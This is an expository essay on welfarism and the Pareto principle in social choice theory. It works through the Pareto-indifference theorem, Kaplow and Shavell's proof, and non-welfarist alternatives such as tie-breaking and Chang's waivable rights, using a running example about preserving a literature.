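# Pareto-based arguments that social evaluation must rest on individual welfare alone

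## Social evaluation, welfarism and the Pareto principle

Welfarism is the view that the social ranking of states of the world depends only on how well off individuals are in them. One family of arguments for it starts from the idea that if everyone is better off in one state than in another, the first state is better. Economists call this the Pareto principle, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, and it is hard to deny. Between the 1950s and the early 2000s, several economists proved that an evaluator who accepts this principle and some further conditions, all of which look modest, can give no weight to liberty, desert or the survival of a culture except for their effects on individual welfare.

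The proofs are short, and almost all of the dispute is about the conditions that go into them. So the vocabulary needs some care.

### States, utilities and social orderings

A state is a complete description of a possible world. It includes who has what, how everyone's life goes, who promised what to whom, which laws are in force, which species and languages exist, and anything else that some method of evaluation might take into account. If the description were incomplete, a defender of rights, for example, could fairly complain that economists had left rights out before the argument began.

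A utility function assigns each state a number for how good that state is for one person, with higher numbers being better for her. "Better for her" could mean that she prefers the state or that her life goes better in it, and we don't need to choose between these readings yet. Ng (1990) calls them "preference welfarism" and "welfare welfarism". The numbers also need a scale. Morreau and Weymark (2016) point out in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* that a utility number without a scale is as meaningless as a length without a unit. A profile is a list of utility functions, one for each person. With two people and a fixed profile, the pair (10, 7) gives the utilities in some state, 10 for person 1 and 7 for person 2.

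A social ordering ranks states as better or worse overall. It is complete, meaning that of any two states, either one is better or they are equally good. It is also transitive, meaning that a state x which ranks no lower than y must rank no lower than z either, whenever y ranks no lower than z. Majority rule can violate transitivity. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, retells the Marquis de Condorcet's example, in which one voter ranks three states x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so majority rule produces a cycle instead of an ordering. A single planner or philosopher has a social ordering as long as her views about which states are better overall are complete and transitive, so the idea doesn't require a vote or a society with a mind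 of its own.

### Respecting unanimity

"The Pareto principle" is a loose name for several conditions. They all compare how well off each person is in one state only with how well off she is in another, so applying them doesn't require judging whether person 1 is better off than person 2.

Under Pareto indifference, two states are equally good socially if each person has the same utility in both. Suppose that a town's street lamps are green in one state and black in another, and that both states give utilities (10, 7). Neither state is then better, regardless of anyone's opinion about the color of the lamps.

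Under weak Pareto, one state is socially better than another if every person has strictly higher utility in it. So (11, 8) is better than (10, 7), but weak Pareto does not rank (11, 7) against (10, 7), because person 2 gains nothing. Strong Pareto requires only that someone has higher utility and no one has lower, so it ranks (11, 7) above (10, 7). It therefore covers every case that weak Pareto covers and some more. Neither condition applies when each person has the same utility in both states, so Pareto indifference has to be a separate condition. When one person gains and the other loses, as between (12, 3) and (7, 7), none of the three conditions ranks the states.

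Roberts finds two motives for accepting the weak Pareto condition, a wish to respect what individuals prefer and a willingness to be guided by nothing else once they all agree. The first is easy to accept, but anyone who values rights or culture has reason to question the second. In *In Defense of Welfarism*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002) start from a different intuition, which they call minimal individual goodness. It holds that if one state is better than another, it must be better for at least one person. Without this requirement, they argue, we might recommend changes that are "empty gestures" and benefit no one.

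Pareto indifference follows from minimal individual goodness. If everyone is equally well off in x and y, nobody is better off in either state, so neither is better. Since the ordering is complete, the two are equally good. Blackorby and colleagues show that minimal individual goodness is equivalent to Pareto indifference combined with a weaker form of strong Pareto, on which a state that is better for some people and worse for none is at least as good as the other.

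### What welfarism includes and excludes

In *Equality of What?* (1979), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave the standard definition of welfarism, the view that the goodness of a state depends only on the goodness of the utilities in it. A welfarist can therefore rank two states from their lists of utilities without knowing anything else about them.

Utilitarianism, which ranks states by the sum of utilities, is only one welfarist rule, though people often take "welfarism" to mean utilitarianism. Other welfarist rules can rank states very differently. Leximin ranks them by the utility of the worst-off person, then, if those are equal, by the utility of the second worst-off, and so on. Prioritarianism, which the philosopher Derek Parfit proposed, gives extra weight to benefits for the badly off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*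 gives the usual formal version, a sum with a separate term for each person, in which an extra unit of well-being adds less the better off that person already is. A simple example is the sum of the square roots of the utilities.

Between (10, 1) and (5, 5), the utilitarian prefers (10, 1) because its total is 11 rather than 10. Leximin favours (5, 5) because the worst-off person has 5 rather than 1. The square-root prioritarian also prefers (5, 5), which scores about 4.47 against 4.16 for (10, 1). If the equal state offers only (4, 4), its prioritarian score is 4, so the prioritarian prefers (10, 1), while leximin still favours the equal state. These are real moral disagreements, even though all three views use only the welfare numbers. The utilitarian has to compare gains and losses across people, while leximin needs only comparisons of level. d’Aspremont (1994), in *Welfarism and Interpersonal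 Comparisons*, accordingly treats utilitarianism as one of several ways to complete a welfarist ranking where the Pareto principle does not rank the options.

Welfarism is also different from the Pareto principle. An evaluator who ranks states only by how close together two people's utilities are is a welfarist, but she violates weak Pareto because she puts (5, 5) above (9, 10), in which both people are better off. Conversely, weak and strong Pareto don't settle any conflict of interests. In 2001, the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell used a theorem to argue against the view that an evaluator could follow these principles wherever they apply and use rights or desert to decide the remaining cases. Pareto indifference is much closer to welfarism. Every welfarist ordering satisfies it, because someone who looks only at utilities can't distinguish two states in which each person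 has the same utility.

Consequentialism holds that only outcomes matter to whether an act or a policy is right, while welfarism is a view about which features of an outcome make it good. Sen (1979), in *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, could therefore criticise utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism. In an example from Suzumura (2016), *Pigou’s “Old” Welfare Economics, Hicks’s Farewell to Welfarism*, a consequentialist who judges policies by the resulting Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, is not a welfarist. Suzumura treats welfarism as a form of consequentialism, but he is classifying the kinds of information people use to judge policies. As a claim about the ranking of states, welfarism allows someone to agree that a state would be better and still refuse to break a promise to bring it about.

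The literature is most likely to mislead a newcomer about equality. Sen counts equality of total utility as a welfarist ideal, but *Revisiting the history of welfare economics* (Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa 2020) lists equality and priority to the worst-off among the values that take economists beyond welfarism. By the definition above, Sen is right as long as the equality is equality of welfare. For example, an evaluator might add up two people's utilities and subtract half the gap between them. She would give (10, 10) a score of 20 and (14, 8) a score of 19, so she would give up some total utility for the sake of equality while considering only utilities. She would also satisfy strong Pareto, since her score always goes up when one person gains and nobody loses. Equality of income or of legal status is not a welfarist ideal, because nobody can tell from the utilities alone whether it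 holds.

Desert fails the test in the same way. Suppose two states both give (12, 6), but person 1 owes his advantage to years of honest work in one and to a fraud that nobody ever discovers in the other. A believer in desert ranks the honest state higher, and she needs to know about the fraud to do so. Rights are similar. Backhouse and colleagues imagine people who care only about their own incomes, and a political regime that has no effect on incomes. A welfarist must then treat it as irrelevant whether the country is a democracy or a dictatorship. Suzumura makes the point with Sen's formal condition of personal liberty, under which each person gets her way over pairs of states that differ only in her private affairs. Applying it requires knowing how the two states differ, and a complete list of everybody's preferences doesn't include that information. Valuing a culture's survival for its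 own sake, rather than for its members' sake, is not welfarist either.

Welfarists can still value liberty and culture. A free press may well make people's lives go better, and that benefit counts in full through their utilities. But as Baujard (2022) explains in *Ethics and technique in welfare economics*, welfarism allows rights and freedom only instrumental value. How much this excludes depends on how broadly well-being is defined. Blackorby and colleagues, who defend welfarism, concede that their axioms would lose much of their appeal without an account of well-being that covers every aspect of a good life.

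### Where the question came from

In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins persuaded much of his profession that comparisons between different people's utilities had no objective basis. This was a problem for the welfare economics of the day, which held, at least on the usual reading, that governments should maximise the sum of utilities. Abram Bergson replied in 1938 with the social welfare function, a ranking of economic situations that an economist takes as given from outside economics. As Suzumura recounts, Paul Samuelson interpreted the function very broadly in 1947, letting it express any ethical belief that ranked situations consistently, whether held by a benevolent despot, a misanthrope, God or a "group mind".

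The social welfare function that became standard depends only on individual utilities, and Blackorby and colleagues describe Bergson–Samuelson functions this way. Their description matches how economists came to use these functions, but welfarism was an extra restriction on Samuelson's idea, and for a long time it had no name.

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 how a society could arrive at such a ranking from its members' own rankings. He proved that no rule can do this for every possible combination of individual rankings if it also satisfies weak Pareto, ranks each pair of states using only individuals' rankings of that pair, and makes nobody a dictator. In 1970, Sen widened Arrow's framework so that a rule could use utility functions as well as rankings, so it became natural to ask what information a given rule uses.

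In *On Weights and Measures*, Sen (1977) treated the familiar conditions on social judgement as ways of ruling out some kinds of information. He used "welfarism" for admitting only information about personal welfare, and he meant it as a criticism because he thought the restriction far too tight. John Hicks had used "Economic Welfarism" in 1959, also for a view he was giving up. Backhouse and colleagues take Hicks to have meant a concern with the part of welfare that money can measure, and they report that the term spread only after Sen had invented it independently. Suzumura thinks Hicks was giving up much more than that, and he has some evidence, since Hicks complained that the textbook theory of monopoly left out security, freedom and equity.

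### A language and its literature

A holistic term is a part of a social evaluation that responds to a feature of society as a whole, and not through anyone's utility. Economists have valued such features more than their official theory allows. According to Backhouse and colleagues, Alfred Marshall thought "the vigorous life of the whole" a better criterion than the utilitarian one, and Arthur Pigou, usually seen as the model of a utilitarian economist, held that a variety of individuals is better than a population of identical people.

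A small example can test whether a holistic term is compatible with the Pareto conditions. It has two people and a language with a literature, where L = 1 if the literature survives and L = 0 if it is lost. By stipulation, its fate affects neither person's utility, because neither of them reads the language, cares about it, or benefits from its existence. Real languages are hardly ever like this, but the stipulation is needed because if the literature's survival made person 1 happier, her utility would already include the gain, and one could not tell whether an evaluator valued the literature itself or her welfare.

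Now take an evaluator who ranks states by

F = U1 + U2 + 2L.

The first two terms are the utilitarian sum. The last is a holistic term, and its coefficient makes the survival of the literature worth as much as two more units of utility for one person, on whatever scale the evaluator has fixed. Let x and y be states with the same utilities, (10, 10), where the literature survives in x but is lost in y. Then F is 22 in x and 20 in y.

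This evaluator is not fanatical. She counts both people equally, welcomes any gain to either of them when the fate of the literature is unchanged, and ranks x above y without requiring either of them to give up anything. Can anyone who respects unanimity hold F?

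## The proof for a single society: from Pareto indifference to Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

F is inconsistent with Pareto indifference. The states x and y both give utilities (10, 10), so Pareto indifference makes them equally good, but F ranks x two points higher. This example covers only one pair of states and one formula. An evaluator might try to give the literature some other role, such as counting it only when the two people's interests conflict. A theorem from 1990 rules that out if her ranking is transitive.

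### From ties to the whole ranking

For a fixed set of states, a fixed set of people and a fixed utility function for each person, let U(x) be the list of everyone's utilities in state x. A social ordering of the states is welfarist if there is a ranking of these lists such that x is at least as good as y exactly when U(x) ranks at least as high as U(y). In *Anonymous Single-Profile Welfarism*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004) prove that a social ordering is welfarist if and only if it satisfies Pareto indifference, a result that Blackorby, Donaldson and John Weymark first published in 1990.

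One half is already familiar: every welfarist ordering satisfies Pareto indifference. For the other half, take an ordering that satisfies Pareto indifference, and suppose that it ranks x at least as high as y. Let w be any state with the same utilities as x, and z any state with the same utilities as y. Then:

- w is exactly as good as x, by Pareto indifference;
- x is at least as good as y, by supposition;
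- y is exactly as good as z, by Pareto indifference.

By transitivity, w is at least as good as z. So once the evaluator has compared one state with utilities (10, 10) to one with utilities (12, 9), she must rank every other pair of states with those two lists the same way, however much w and x differ in their languages, laws and broken promises.

We can therefore rank the lists themselves. List u ranks at least as high as list v if some state with utilities u is at least as good as some state with utilities v. The previous step guarantees that choosing different states with the same utilities would not change the answer. The new ranking is complete because the social ordering can compare a state that has list u with a state that has list v. It is also transitive. If u ranks at least as high as v, and v at least as high as q, then any three states with these lists stand in the same order.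 The state with u is then at least as good as the state with q, so u ranks at least as high as q, which completes the proof.

The proof needs few assumptions. Blackorby and colleagues note that it requires none about how many states there are. The proof also doesn't change when they add an explicit record of non-welfare facts to the model, some about society as a whole and some about each person. The ranking of states doesn't have to be complete either. An evaluator who finds some states impossible to compare can follow the same steps, as long as she counts states with equal utilities as equally good, though her ranking of lists of utilities will be incomplete.

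Without transitivity, Pareto indifference does not imply welfarism. Suppose an evaluator ranks states by F, except that she calls two states equally good whenever they give everyone the same utilities. Let z be a third state, with utilities (12, 9), in which the literature has disappeared, so that F is 21. She ranks x above z, by 22 to 21, and z above y, by 21 to 20, but she calls x and y equally good. She satisfies Pareto indifference, because x and y are the only two states with matching utilities. Yet she is not a welfarist, because she ranks (10, 10) above (12, 9) when the literature survives in the (10, 10) state and below it when the literature is gone. Her judgements are intransitive, since if x is better than z and z is better than y, x should be better than y.

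People sometimes doubt that "equally good" is transitive. Sakamoto's *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) cites a 1956 example by R. Duncan Luce. A coffee drinker can't taste a very small amount of added sugar, so she is indifferent between each cup and the next, slightly sweeter one. After thousands of additions, transitivity would make her indifferent between black coffee and syrup, which she isn't. The example does little to weaken the proof here, because it depends on differences too small to notice, whereas x and y give each person exactly the same utility. Also, no utility function in which equal numbers mean indifference could describe her, because all the cups would need the same number. Assuming that people have such utility functions therefore already excludes her case.

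The theorem does need everyone to have a utility in both states, and Sakamoto shows how badly things go if we stretch Pareto indifference to cover people who exist in only one of them. Suppose that two states count as equally good when one person exists in only one of them and everybody else is equally well off in both. With two people, and a dash for someone who doesn't exist, this gives the chain

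(10, 10), (–, 10), (11, 10), (11, –), (11, 11).

Each step changes only one person's situation, and that person is absent from one of the two states being compared, so each state would be as good as the next. By transitivity, (10, 10) would be as good as (11, 11), which contradicts weak Pareto. All the results in this section are therefore about a fixed list of people.

### How much of this is a restatement?

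A transitive ranking satisfies Pareto indifference if and only if it is welfarist. So someone who cares about the literature for its own sake has a direct reason to reject Pareto indifference, because x has a literature in it and y doesn't. The theorem has almost no force as an argument against her, since telling her that her view violates Pareto indifference is hardly different from telling her that it isn't welfarist, which she already knew.

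The proof is more useful to people who haven't made up their minds. Pareto indifference applies only when each person is equally well off under both options, and in a case like the color of the street lamps it looks harmless. Welfarism covers every comparison, including cases where some people gain and others lose. It's easy to accept Pareto indifference without noticing that it commits you to welfarism, as the evaluator with the exception to F did.

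Minimal individual goodness, which Blackorby and colleagues credit to the philosopher Robert Goodin, is the condition that a better state must be better for someone. It gives Pareto indifference some support beyond its appeal in easy cases, but the lover of literature will reject it too, because of the same pair of states. Goodin's condition also implies Pareto indifference only if the ranking of states is complete. Without completeness, two states may be incomparable when neither is better than the other, so an evaluator who thinks that x and y are incomparable can accept Goodin's condition and still reject Pareto indifference.

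There is an odder limitation. When no two different states give the same utilities, Pareto indifference never applies, so every ordering satisfies it and, by the theorem, every ordering is welfarist. Blackorby and colleagues illustrate this with two people, one of whom works hard. Their example has states x, y and z of its own, unrelated to the fate of the literature:

| State | Person 1: utility | Person 1: effort | Person 2: utility | Person 2: effort |
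|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | hardworking | 0 | not hardworking |
| y | 0 | hardworking | 1 | not hardworking |
| z | 0 | not hardworking | 1 | hardworking |

Suppose at first that only x and y exist. An evaluator who believes in desert prefers x, where the hard worker is the one who does well. Her ranking counts as welfarist, because a ranking of lists that puts (1, 0) above (0, 1) reproduces it. We cannot tell from the ranking alone that her reason was desert.

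State z is x with the two people's efforts and utilities exchanged, so an evaluator who is impartial between named individuals should call x and z equally good. States y and z have the same utilities, so Pareto indifference makes them equally good. Transitivity then makes x as good as y, so once z is included, the evaluator can no longer favour the hard worker. Blackorby and colleagues generalize this in a theorem. Its extra premises are a condition of impartiality, which applies only when people exchange their non-welfare characteristics along with their utilities, and an assumption that there are enough states for such exchanges to exist. The ranking of lists must then ignore who has which utility.

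The impartiality condition is mild, since it lets effort matter. Pareto indifference, combined with a sufficiently varied set of states, is what excludes effort. Assuming this variety seems reasonable when states are complete descriptions of possible worlds, because if a change in the law or the landscape altered somebody's utility, one could nearly always restore it by adjusting what else she has.

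If a state is a complete history of the world, its description already includes how well everyone's life goes, so there is only one utility profile to consider. Blackorby and colleagues take this argument for using a single profile seriously, though most social choice theory compares many profiles. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem also uses a single profile.

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

Kaplow and Shavell came to the subject through legal rules. They had found that each leading idea of fairness they examined would make everybody worse off in some circumstances, most simply when everyone is in the same position. One such idea is that whoever causes an accident must compensate the victim. Suppose that each person causes one accident and suffers one every year, that each accident does $100 of damage, and that claims for compensation cost each person $10 a year in legal fees. Suppose also that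 the rule makes nobody more careful. Everyone then pays $100 in compensation and receives $100, so the rule leaves each person $10 a year worse off than if they had all borne their own damage. When people are identically placed, any rule that raises total welfare raises it for each of them, so a principle that ever overrides total welfare in such a society harms all its members.

Real societies are not like that, and a defender of compensation could reply that her principle is meant for cases in which injurers and victims are different people. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, drop the assumption that people are identically placed. They argue against any view of social welfare that gives weight to anything besides the effects of policies on individuals' utilities. They think the public at large, many policymakers and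 a number of economists hold such views. The title of the working paper, *Any Non-Individualistic Social Welfare Function Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1999), was equally general.

The theorem rests on two assumptions besides a complete and transitive social ordering. First, there is some finely divisible good, such as rice or money, that everyone wants more of, so each person's utility rises if everyone gets the same additional amount and nothing else changes. Second, the social ordering is continuous in that good, so if x is strictly better than y, x remains better when everyone in y gets a small enough extra amount. Neither assumption restricts the non-welfare features of states, which need not come in degrees.

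Now suppose that an evaluator's ordering meets both assumptions but isn't welfarist.

1. There are two states, x and y, in which every person has the same utility, although the evaluator ranks x strictly above y. If there were no such pair, her ordering would satisfy Pareto indifference and would be welfarist after all.
2. Let y+ be a state exactly like y, except that each person has a small extra amount of the good.
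3. By continuity, if the amount is small enough, the evaluator still ranks x above y+.
4. Each person has higher utility in y+ than in y, because everyone wants more of the good. Since utilities in x and y are the same, each person also has higher utility in y+ than in x.
5. Weak Pareto requires y+ to be better than x, and the evaluator has them the other way round.

So a non-welfarist ordering that is continuous in such a good must violate weak Pareto.

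The first line depends on what "non-welfarist" means. Sakamoto observes that Kaplow and Shavell treat being non-welfarist as equivalent to violating Pareto indifference. The 1990 theorem justifies this for one society with fixed utility functions. Some critics, including Marc Fleurbaey and colleagues, think welfarism, properly understood, is a claim about many possible profiles, which makes the title of the 2001 article too broad.

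The rest of the proof depends on the choice of y+. The proof doesn't require anyone to care about the literature, the fairness of the courts, or whatever else made x seem better. If someone has a taste for fairness, her utility already includes it. The good can be quite trivial, since the proof uses it only to turn equal utilities into a gain for everyone.

### The literature against half a unit each

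In the running example, let the good be rice, and suppose that each additional sack adds one unit to the utility of whoever gets it. The evaluator with F = U1 + U2 + 2L ranks x above y, by 22 to 20. Now suppose each person in y gets half a sack more. F for y rises to 10.5 + 10.5 + 0 = 21, which is still below the 22 for x. The evaluator therefore prefers x, although both people are worse off in it and neither gets anything from the literature she is saving.

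More generally, if both people gain d units, F in the improved state is 20 + 2d. This is less than 22 whenever d is less than 1, so F overrides every common gain smaller than one unit each. When d is exactly 1, F ranks the two states equally, which also violates weak Pareto because both people are strictly better off in one of them. F ranks the improved state higher only when d is greater than 1. F can also override unequal gains. If one person gains 1.5 and the other 0.3, F is 21.8, so the state with the literature still ranks higher.

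A smaller coefficient narrows this range, but only a coefficient of zero eliminates it. With 0.02 in place of 2, F would override only common gains of less than 0.01 each. A larger population also narrows the range. If F adds up the utilities of a million people and keeps the term 2L, it overrides equal gains of less than two millionths of a unit per person, though the total that people would give up for the literature is still almost two units. Putting the literature somewhere else in the formula doesn't help either. An evaluator who multiplies total utility by 1.1 when the literature survives also gets 22 for x and 20 for y, so she overrides every common gain below one unit.

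The theorem explains why such repairs fail. Kaplow and Shavell stress that one can construct a conflict wherever a non-welfare factor carries weight, but they don't claim that such conflicts are common. Nearly every actual policy has losers, and perhaps no government will ever have to choose between a literature and half a sack of rice for each citizen, with nothing else at stake. They consider this irrelevant because their claim is about what an evaluator can consistently believe. If she endorses a principle, she must accept what it implies in every case it covers, however unusual.

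They are right about consistency. A person who says that she always sides with unanimous interests, and also that the literature is worth two units of utility, contradicts herself even if nobody ever offers her the rice. But how rarely the two beliefs conflict matters to someone still deciding which to give up. If saving the literature never lowers the two people's total utility by more than two units, and hardly ever leaves both of them worse off, she may find an occasional violation of weak Pareto easier to accept than a theory in which a literature has no value in itself.

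Sen had shown in 1970 that even a minimal principle of individual liberty can conflict with weak Pareto, and he counted this against the Pareto principle. Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, leans toward the same view. He argues that if we are willing to trade welfare against other values, we may judge a change to be an improvement even though it leaves everyone slightly worse off, provided that it makes things much fairer. A defender of F would have to say the same. This isn't absurd, but it means telling both people that the state in which they each have less is better, for a reason that has nothing to do with either of them.

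She might try to avoid saying it by letting unanimity come first. On this plan she follows weak Pareto whenever it applies and uses F for the rest, so that literature matters only where the two people disagree. The plan breaks down with three states:

- x, with utilities (10, 10) and the literature, so that F is 22;
- z, with utilities (12, 9.5) and no literature, so that F is 21.5;
- y+, with utilities (10.5, 10.5) and no literature, so that F is 21.

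The two people disagree about x and z, so the evaluator uses F, which ranks x above z. They also disagree about z and y+, and F ranks z above y+. But both are better off in y+ than in x, so weak Pareto ranks y+ above x. The evaluator therefore ranks x above z, z above y+ and y+ above x, so whichever of the three states she chooses, she ranks another above it.

Sher found a cycle of this kind in a method that Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed in 2016 for judging small tax reforms. Each person gets a weight, which measures how valuable it is to let her have another dollar. The weight can depend on how much she would benefit, as it does for a utilitarian, but also on other things, so a libertarian could give greater weight to people who have already paid a lot of tax. A reform that leaves revenue unchanged is desirable if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses, and the government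 has no overall objective to maximise. Saez and Stantcheva proved that any tax policy that is optimal by this local test is also locally Pareto efficient, meaning that no small change could make some people better off without hurting others. Their method seemed to combine respect for unanimity with values other than welfare, despite Kaplow and Shavell's theorem.

Sher proves that, unless the weights have an essentially utilitarian structure, the comparisons rank some tax policies in a cycle, with the first better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first. These cycles arise in exactly the cases for which Saez and Stantcheva designed their method. Sher sketches an alternative that combines utilitarian and libertarian aims and ranks all tax policies consistently, but the policy it recommends may not be Pareto efficient. He thinks that caring about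 rights as well as welfare justifies this possible inefficiency.

### What continuity contributes

The 1990 theorem assumes Pareto indifference. A non-welfarist has every reason to deny this, and she can then prefer x to y without making either person worse off. Kaplow and Shavell assume weak Pareto instead. To deny that, she has to hold that a state can be worse even though everyone is better off in it, and very few people want to hold that. This is why their theorem attracted so much more attention, although both proofs reach the same conclusion.

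Steps 2 to 5 of the proof show that, given continuity and a good that everyone wants, an ordering that satisfies weak Pareto must also satisfy Pareto indifference. The 1990 theorem then completes the proof. Continuity is used only to get from a premise about cases in which everyone gains to a premise about cases in which nobody gains or loses, and the second premise is the one that excludes the literature.

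Other economists had noticed these links between the Pareto conditions. Suzumura (2001), in *Pareto principles from Inch to Ell*, adds a fourth condition to the usual three, "full Pareto", which combines strong Pareto with Pareto indifference. Suzumura describes each state by how much of a divisible good each individual has and by all other features of the world, and proves that all four principles are equivalent under some further conditions. Sakamoto notes that parts of this result and of Weymark's 1993 work are formally equivalent to Kaplow and Shavell's theorem.

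Suzumura's equivalence proves more than Kaplow and Shavell need, because it derives strong Pareto from weak Pareto. For this he assumes the "possibility of compensation", meaning that if society prefers x to y, a large enough increase in any one individual's share of the good in y can reverse the preference. He concedes that this assumption may look strong, but considers it indispensable for his theorem and notes that writers on the fair division of indivisible goods routinely make it.

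A rule that ranks states only by the utility of the worst-off person illustrates the problem. It satisfies weak Pareto, because when everyone gains, the worst-off position improves. It also satisfies Pareto indifference, and it is continuous in rice if individual utilities are. But it ranks (11, 7) and (10, 7) as equally good, so it violates strong Pareto. It also violates the possibility of compensation, because no amount of rice for the first person could make up for a fall in the second person's utility from 7 to 6. The rule is nonetheless welfarist and consistent with Kaplow and Shavell's argument. Their conclusion requires only the step from weak Pareto to Pareto indifference, for which continuity is enough.

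Economists often assume continuity for convenience, which is a poor reason to give up on rights or literature. Woo (2018), in *Kaplow–Shavell welfarism without continuity*, agrees that the assumption is problematic and rebuilds the theorem on proximity preservation, a condition weaker than any version of continuity. Woo argues for this condition on the grounds that a careful evaluation shouldn't magnify small errors. That is a good argument for an official who has to estimate people's utilities from imperfect data, since a tiny mistake about rice could otherwise decide whether a literature survives. It has less force if the question is which state really is better, because then there are no measurements to get wrong.

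Some well-regarded welfarist rules aren't continuous either. Leximin ranks (5, 9) above (5, 8), because the worst-off person has 5 in both states and the other person is better off in the first. But if the person with 5 in the first state loses any welfare, however little, leximin ranks the second state higher. Anyone who thinks that all reasonable social orderings are continuous must therefore reject leximin as well as F.

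The debate about continuity, however, doesn't affect the evaluator with F, since her ordering is already continuous. She values the whole literature at two units of welfare, which a sufficiently small amount of rice can't outweigh. The same is true of anyone who thinks a holistic good is worth some definite amount of welfare. Making the literature infinitely valuable would be worse, because she would then have to rank x above y+ no matter how much rice everyone got. If she wants to keep weak Pareto and a transitive ranking, she can still make the literature worth less than any gain in welfare, however small, so that it only breaks ties between states she would rank equally by their utilities.

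## Rules that respect unanimity and still count something besides welfare

Tie-breaking is the simplest way to give weight to the literature without violating weak Pareto. The evaluator ranks states by U1 + U2 and considers L only when two totals are equal. If both people have 10 in x and in y, but the literature survives only in x, she ranks x above y. Her ranking satisfies weak Pareto because the total rises whenever everyone gains. It is also transitive because, like alphabetical order, it compares by one criterion first and uses the next only to break ties.

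The tie-breaking rule isn't continuous, because one extra grain of rice for each person in y is enough to make y better than x. The law professor Howard Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, uses tie-breaking to show how someone who drops continuity can respect unanimity without being a welfarist. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, say that they would not take seriously a notion of fairness that only ever broke exact ties. Someone who loves the literature may well agree with them, because this evaluator would let it be lost if saving it lowered one person's utility by a thousandth of a unit and left the other's unchanged. Exact ties also almost never occur when utilities can take any value.

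But ties are more common under some welfarist rules than others. Suppose she ranks states by the utility of the worst-off person and breaks ties with L. A state with utilities (10, 50) and no literature then ties with x, since the worst-off person has 10 in both, so L selects x. Person 2 loses 40 units for the sake of the literature. The rule still satisfies weak Pareto, but not strong Pareto.

Suppose that every distribution of utility is possible both with and without the literature, and that her ranking of the states without it is continuous. Then she can't give the literature more weight than a tie-breaker has and still keep weak Pareto and a complete, transitive ranking. To see why, let w be a state without the literature and with utilities (12.4, 9).

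1. By weak Pareto, x is worse than a state without the literature in which both people have slightly more than 10, however small the difference.
2. Suppose she ranks w above y. By continuity, she also ranks w above some state without the literature in which both people have slightly more than 10.
3. By transitivity, w is above x.

If she ranks w below y, she must also rank w below x, by the same argument with slightly less than 10. So the literature can affect how she ranks x against w only if she thinks w and y are exactly equal. This holds whatever rule she uses to weigh one person's gains against another's. To give the literature more weight than this, she has to give up one of the assumptions.

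### Following F until everyone objects

She could keep F = U1 + U2 + 2L and abandon it only where everyone strictly prefers the state it ranks lower. This plan produces cycles, as in the earlier case of (12, 9.5), and w, x and y+ form another.

| State | Utilities | Literature | U1 + U2 | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (10, 10) | survives | 20 | 22 |
| w | (12.4, 9) | lost | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| y+ | (10.5, 10.5) | lost | 21 | 21 |

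F ranks x above w and w above y+, but unanimity ranks y+ above x, so the three rankings form a cycle. Any state without the literature can take the place of w if its total is between 21 and 22 and one person has 10 or less.

If she gives up transitivity, she can count the literature at its full two units of weight when x and w are the only options, far more than it would get as a tie-breaker. A transitive ranking that satisfies weak Pareto must keep y+ above x, so it must depart from F, either by not putting x above w or by not putting w above y+. She has no reason based on F to prefer one of these changes to the other.

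### Leaving some pairs unranked

Another possibility is to allow an incomplete ranking. Suppose she calls one state better than another only if it is at least as good for each person and for the literature, and better in at least one of these respects. She then ranks x above y. Her judgements are transitive, and she never calls a state better when everyone is worse off in it. But y+ is better than x for both people and worse for the literature, so she ranks neither above the other. This violates Weak Pareto, which requires her to rank y+ above x.

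Even if y+ offered (1,000, 1,000), she would still have no view, because she treats the literature like a third person whose loss nobody else's gain can make up for. She also runs into trouble when she has to act. She has no objection to moving from y+ to x, or from x to a state with utilities (9.9, 10.2) and no literature, since the second move is good for person 2 and bad for person 1. Both people are then worse off than they were in y+, and the literature is still lost.

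A milder version treats the value of the literature as vague. She might say only that it is worth between zero and two units, and call one state better than another if it is at least as good at every value in that range and better at some. She then ranks an improved version of y above x once each person gains a full unit, and has no view when the common gain is smaller. This seems to me the most natural position for someone who values the literature but can't put a number on it. It still violates weak Pareto when each person gains less than one unit, which is also when F overrides the common gain.

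She can restore weak Pareto by adding that a state is always better if everyone is strictly better off in it. Her judgements stay transitive under the first version of the rule, because if one step makes everyone better off and the other makes nobody worse off, the two together make everyone better off. But any common gain, however small, now outweighs the literature, which is a tie-breaker again. She also can no longer make trade-offs between people, because she has no view when one person gains and the other loses.

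### Chang's waivable rights

Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, wants a complete and transitive ranking that obeys weak Pareto and uses fairness for more than breaking ties. He sees fairness as a way to settle conflicts of interest, and there is no conflict when everyone wants the same change. Under his proposal, each person has a right to the outcome that is best by some standard of fairness. People can waive this right only unanimously, so any one person can insist on the fair outcome unless everyone prefers another.

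Chang also calls his standard of fairness F, and it can be any complete ranking that sometimes violates weak Pareto, so the formula with the literature qualifies. His first rule, F*, applies to a finite set of feasible options, meaning those society could actually choose. One option dominates another if everyone is strictly better off in it. The procedure is as follows.

1. Find the options that F ranks highest. These are the ones people have a right to.
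2. If no feasible option dominates some of these, put those in set A, at the top of the new ranking.
3. From the remaining F-best options, remove any that another of them dominates. The rest form set C, and they rank equally with each other.
4. Put every option that dominates a member of C in set B, which ranks above C and below A.
5. Put everything else in set D, below C.
6. Apply the same steps separately inside B and inside D, and continue until every option has a place.

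The ranking can't violate weak Pareto. Nothing dominates a member of A. If an option dominates a member of B, it also dominates the member of C that the B member dominates, so it belongs in B too. An option in D that dominated a member of C would have gone into B at step 4. The ranking is transitive because each round only divides the options into higher and lower groups.

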